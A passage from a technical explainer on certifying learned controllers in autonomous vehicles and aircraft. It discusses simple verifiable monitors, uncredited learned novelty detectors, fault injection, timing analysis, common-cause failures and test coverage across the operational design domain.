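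Developers add a detector because they can't verify the learned controller in unfamiliar situations. If the detector is a neural network, they can't easily verify it there either. It receives the same images as the controller, and its behaviour also depends on data instead of written instructions, a difference that Delseny and colleagues consider fundamental for certification. Nobody can list every input that should raise an alarm.

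The detector's task is easier in some respects, because it outputs one number and an unnecessary alarm is often harmless. Some detectors are also simple enough that engineers could verify every line of code, such as one that computes a Mahalanobis distance from eight readings. Verifying that the code computes the distance correctly wouldn't establish whether dangerous situations have large distances.

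### Crediting only a simple monitor

The most direct solution is to claim safety credit only for a monitor that engineers can verify completely, such as the recoverability check from the braking example. F3269 suits this approach best. It may also allow developers to upgrade the learned controller later with little change to the approval.

NASA's work on aircraft taxiing provides an example of such a monitor. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, as in Sinha and colleagues' runway test. He and Schumann describe the monitor as traditional software that developers certify separately. It evaluates rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes an earlier version with a rule that raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees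 persists for more than about ten seconds. Engineers can read such a rule, dispute it and test every branch.

But the rule uses the heading that the neural network estimates. If dirt on the lens makes the network report a straight course while the aircraft drifts towards the grass, the rule won't detect the drift. He and colleagues therefore allow for high-integrity external data, such as readings from redundant sensors. F3269 is stricter and requires the monitor to receive only assured data. Much of the difficulty then lies in the input manager, which has to turn camera images or other doubtful readings into data reliable enough for a simple monitor to use. A certified laser scanner that measures distance may be enough for a vehicle on a straight aisle, but it may be impossible to provide such data on a drone that navigates by camera alone.

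Fault injection tests whether the arrangement works. Engineers freeze a sensor, delay a message, corrupt a reading or crash the monitor's processor, and check that the system still reaches a safe state. F3269 requires the system to detect and handle failures of its own components, but doesn't prescribe fault injection. ISO 26262 recommends it, most strongly at the higher ASILs. Testing with a silent monitor is especially useful, because if the switch treats silence as "no alarm", a crashed monitor leaves the learned controller in charge without supervision. Engineers can avoid this by having the monitor send a regular "safe" signal and the switch change to the fallback when that signal stops.

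Timing analysis needs the longest possible delay, because a rare long delay barely changes the average. In the earlier timeline, sensing and scoring took 0.1 seconds, and the brakes took hold at 1.3 seconds, 0.3 seconds before the last useful moment. Suppose one image in 1,000 takes 0.5 seconds because the processor is busy. The average rises by only 0.0004 seconds, but for that image the brakes take hold at 1.7 seconds, which is too late. ISO 26262 likewise compares the time to detect a fault and react with the time in which the fault could cause harm. A gradual switch can use up some of that time. He and Schumann phase out the neural network's commands to avoid harsh transitions, so the timing analysis has to include the phasing-out period.

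### An extra layer without credit

A second option is to keep the learned detector but calculate the risk as if it caught nothing. The developers then don't have to prove a detection rate, but they must meet the safety target without the detector. In the warehouse example they can't, because the learned controller alone would cause 0.001 collisions per hour in unfamiliar situations, against a limit of 0.0003. This option therefore works only if a simple monitor or a better controller already meets the target.

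An uncredited detector still needs to be examined, because it can cause harm. In the warehouse example, its false alarms would add 0.0001 collisions per hour, a third of the permitted total. This calculation includes all of that harm but none of the detector's benefits. Developers can reduce the harm by having the detector slow the vehicle gently instead of stopping it.

They also have to show that the detector can't disturb the credited parts, which ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. A detector as slow as DEXTER, for example, might take computing time that the recoverability check needs if they share a processor. Fault injection here means making the detector raise constant alarms, raise none, return nonsense or stop responding. The credited monitor should work as before in every case.

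This is the most practical way to use a learned detector with a learned controller today. It doesn't require a machine learning standard, and the detector can collect data for UL 4600's indicators while it operates. But it doesn't strengthen the written safety case, so a developer under cost pressure has little reason to keep the detector.

### Assuring the learned detector itself

Developers who want credit for the learned detector have to treat it as a machine-learning component with its own safety requirements. AMLAS offers a process for this, and ARP6983/ED-324 will offer one for supervised models of limited criticality.

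Independence is harder to achieve for a novelty detector than for other safety components. The detector has to learn what is familiar from the situations the controller was trained on, so the two can't have fully independent data. If some of that data came from a camera with a smudged lens, both will treat smudged images as normal. Developers can still use separate test data, a separate team, different software and different sensors.

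A separate sensor matters because one fault can disable both components. Suppose a detector misses 1% of dangerous situations when its own sensor works, but 5% of the controller's dangerous failures come from a dirty camera that blinds the detector too. Its true miss rate for those failures is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

This is six times the tested figure. Improving the detector's algorithm could remove at most the 0.95 percentage points that don't come from the shared camera. A second sensor of another type could remove most of the rest. IEC 61508 requires developers to consider such common-cause failures when they claim that redundancy reduces risk.

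The developers must also test the detector across the operational design domain (ODD), and the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. With 3 floor conditions, 4 lighting levels, 3 loads, 4 speeds and 10 kinds of obstacle, the warehouse has 1,440 combinations. Running 299 trials in each would take 430,560 trials. At three minutes per simulated run, as in the NASA taxiing simulation, one simulator would take about two and a half years. Covering every pair of conditions could take as few as 40 combinations, but might miss a failure that occurs only when the floor is wet, the light is poor and the load is heavy.

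He and Schumann's method uses simulation time more selectively. A statistical model predicts where safe behaviour turns unsafe, and the next simulations concentrate near that boundary. Their analysis also showed that a hand-made training set included aircraft starting at the beginning of the runway but none entering halfway along. If the ODD includes entering there, the developers have to add such runs and check both the controller and the detector on them.

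Tests inside the ODD measure false alarms and some misses. To support a claim about situations outside the ODD, developers have to exceed its limits deliberately, for example with a floor wetter than permitted or light below the minimum level, and measure how far past the limit the detector first reacts. Even a complete set of these tests covers only the documented limits, so developers have to state which kinds of change the integrity claim for a learned detector covers.
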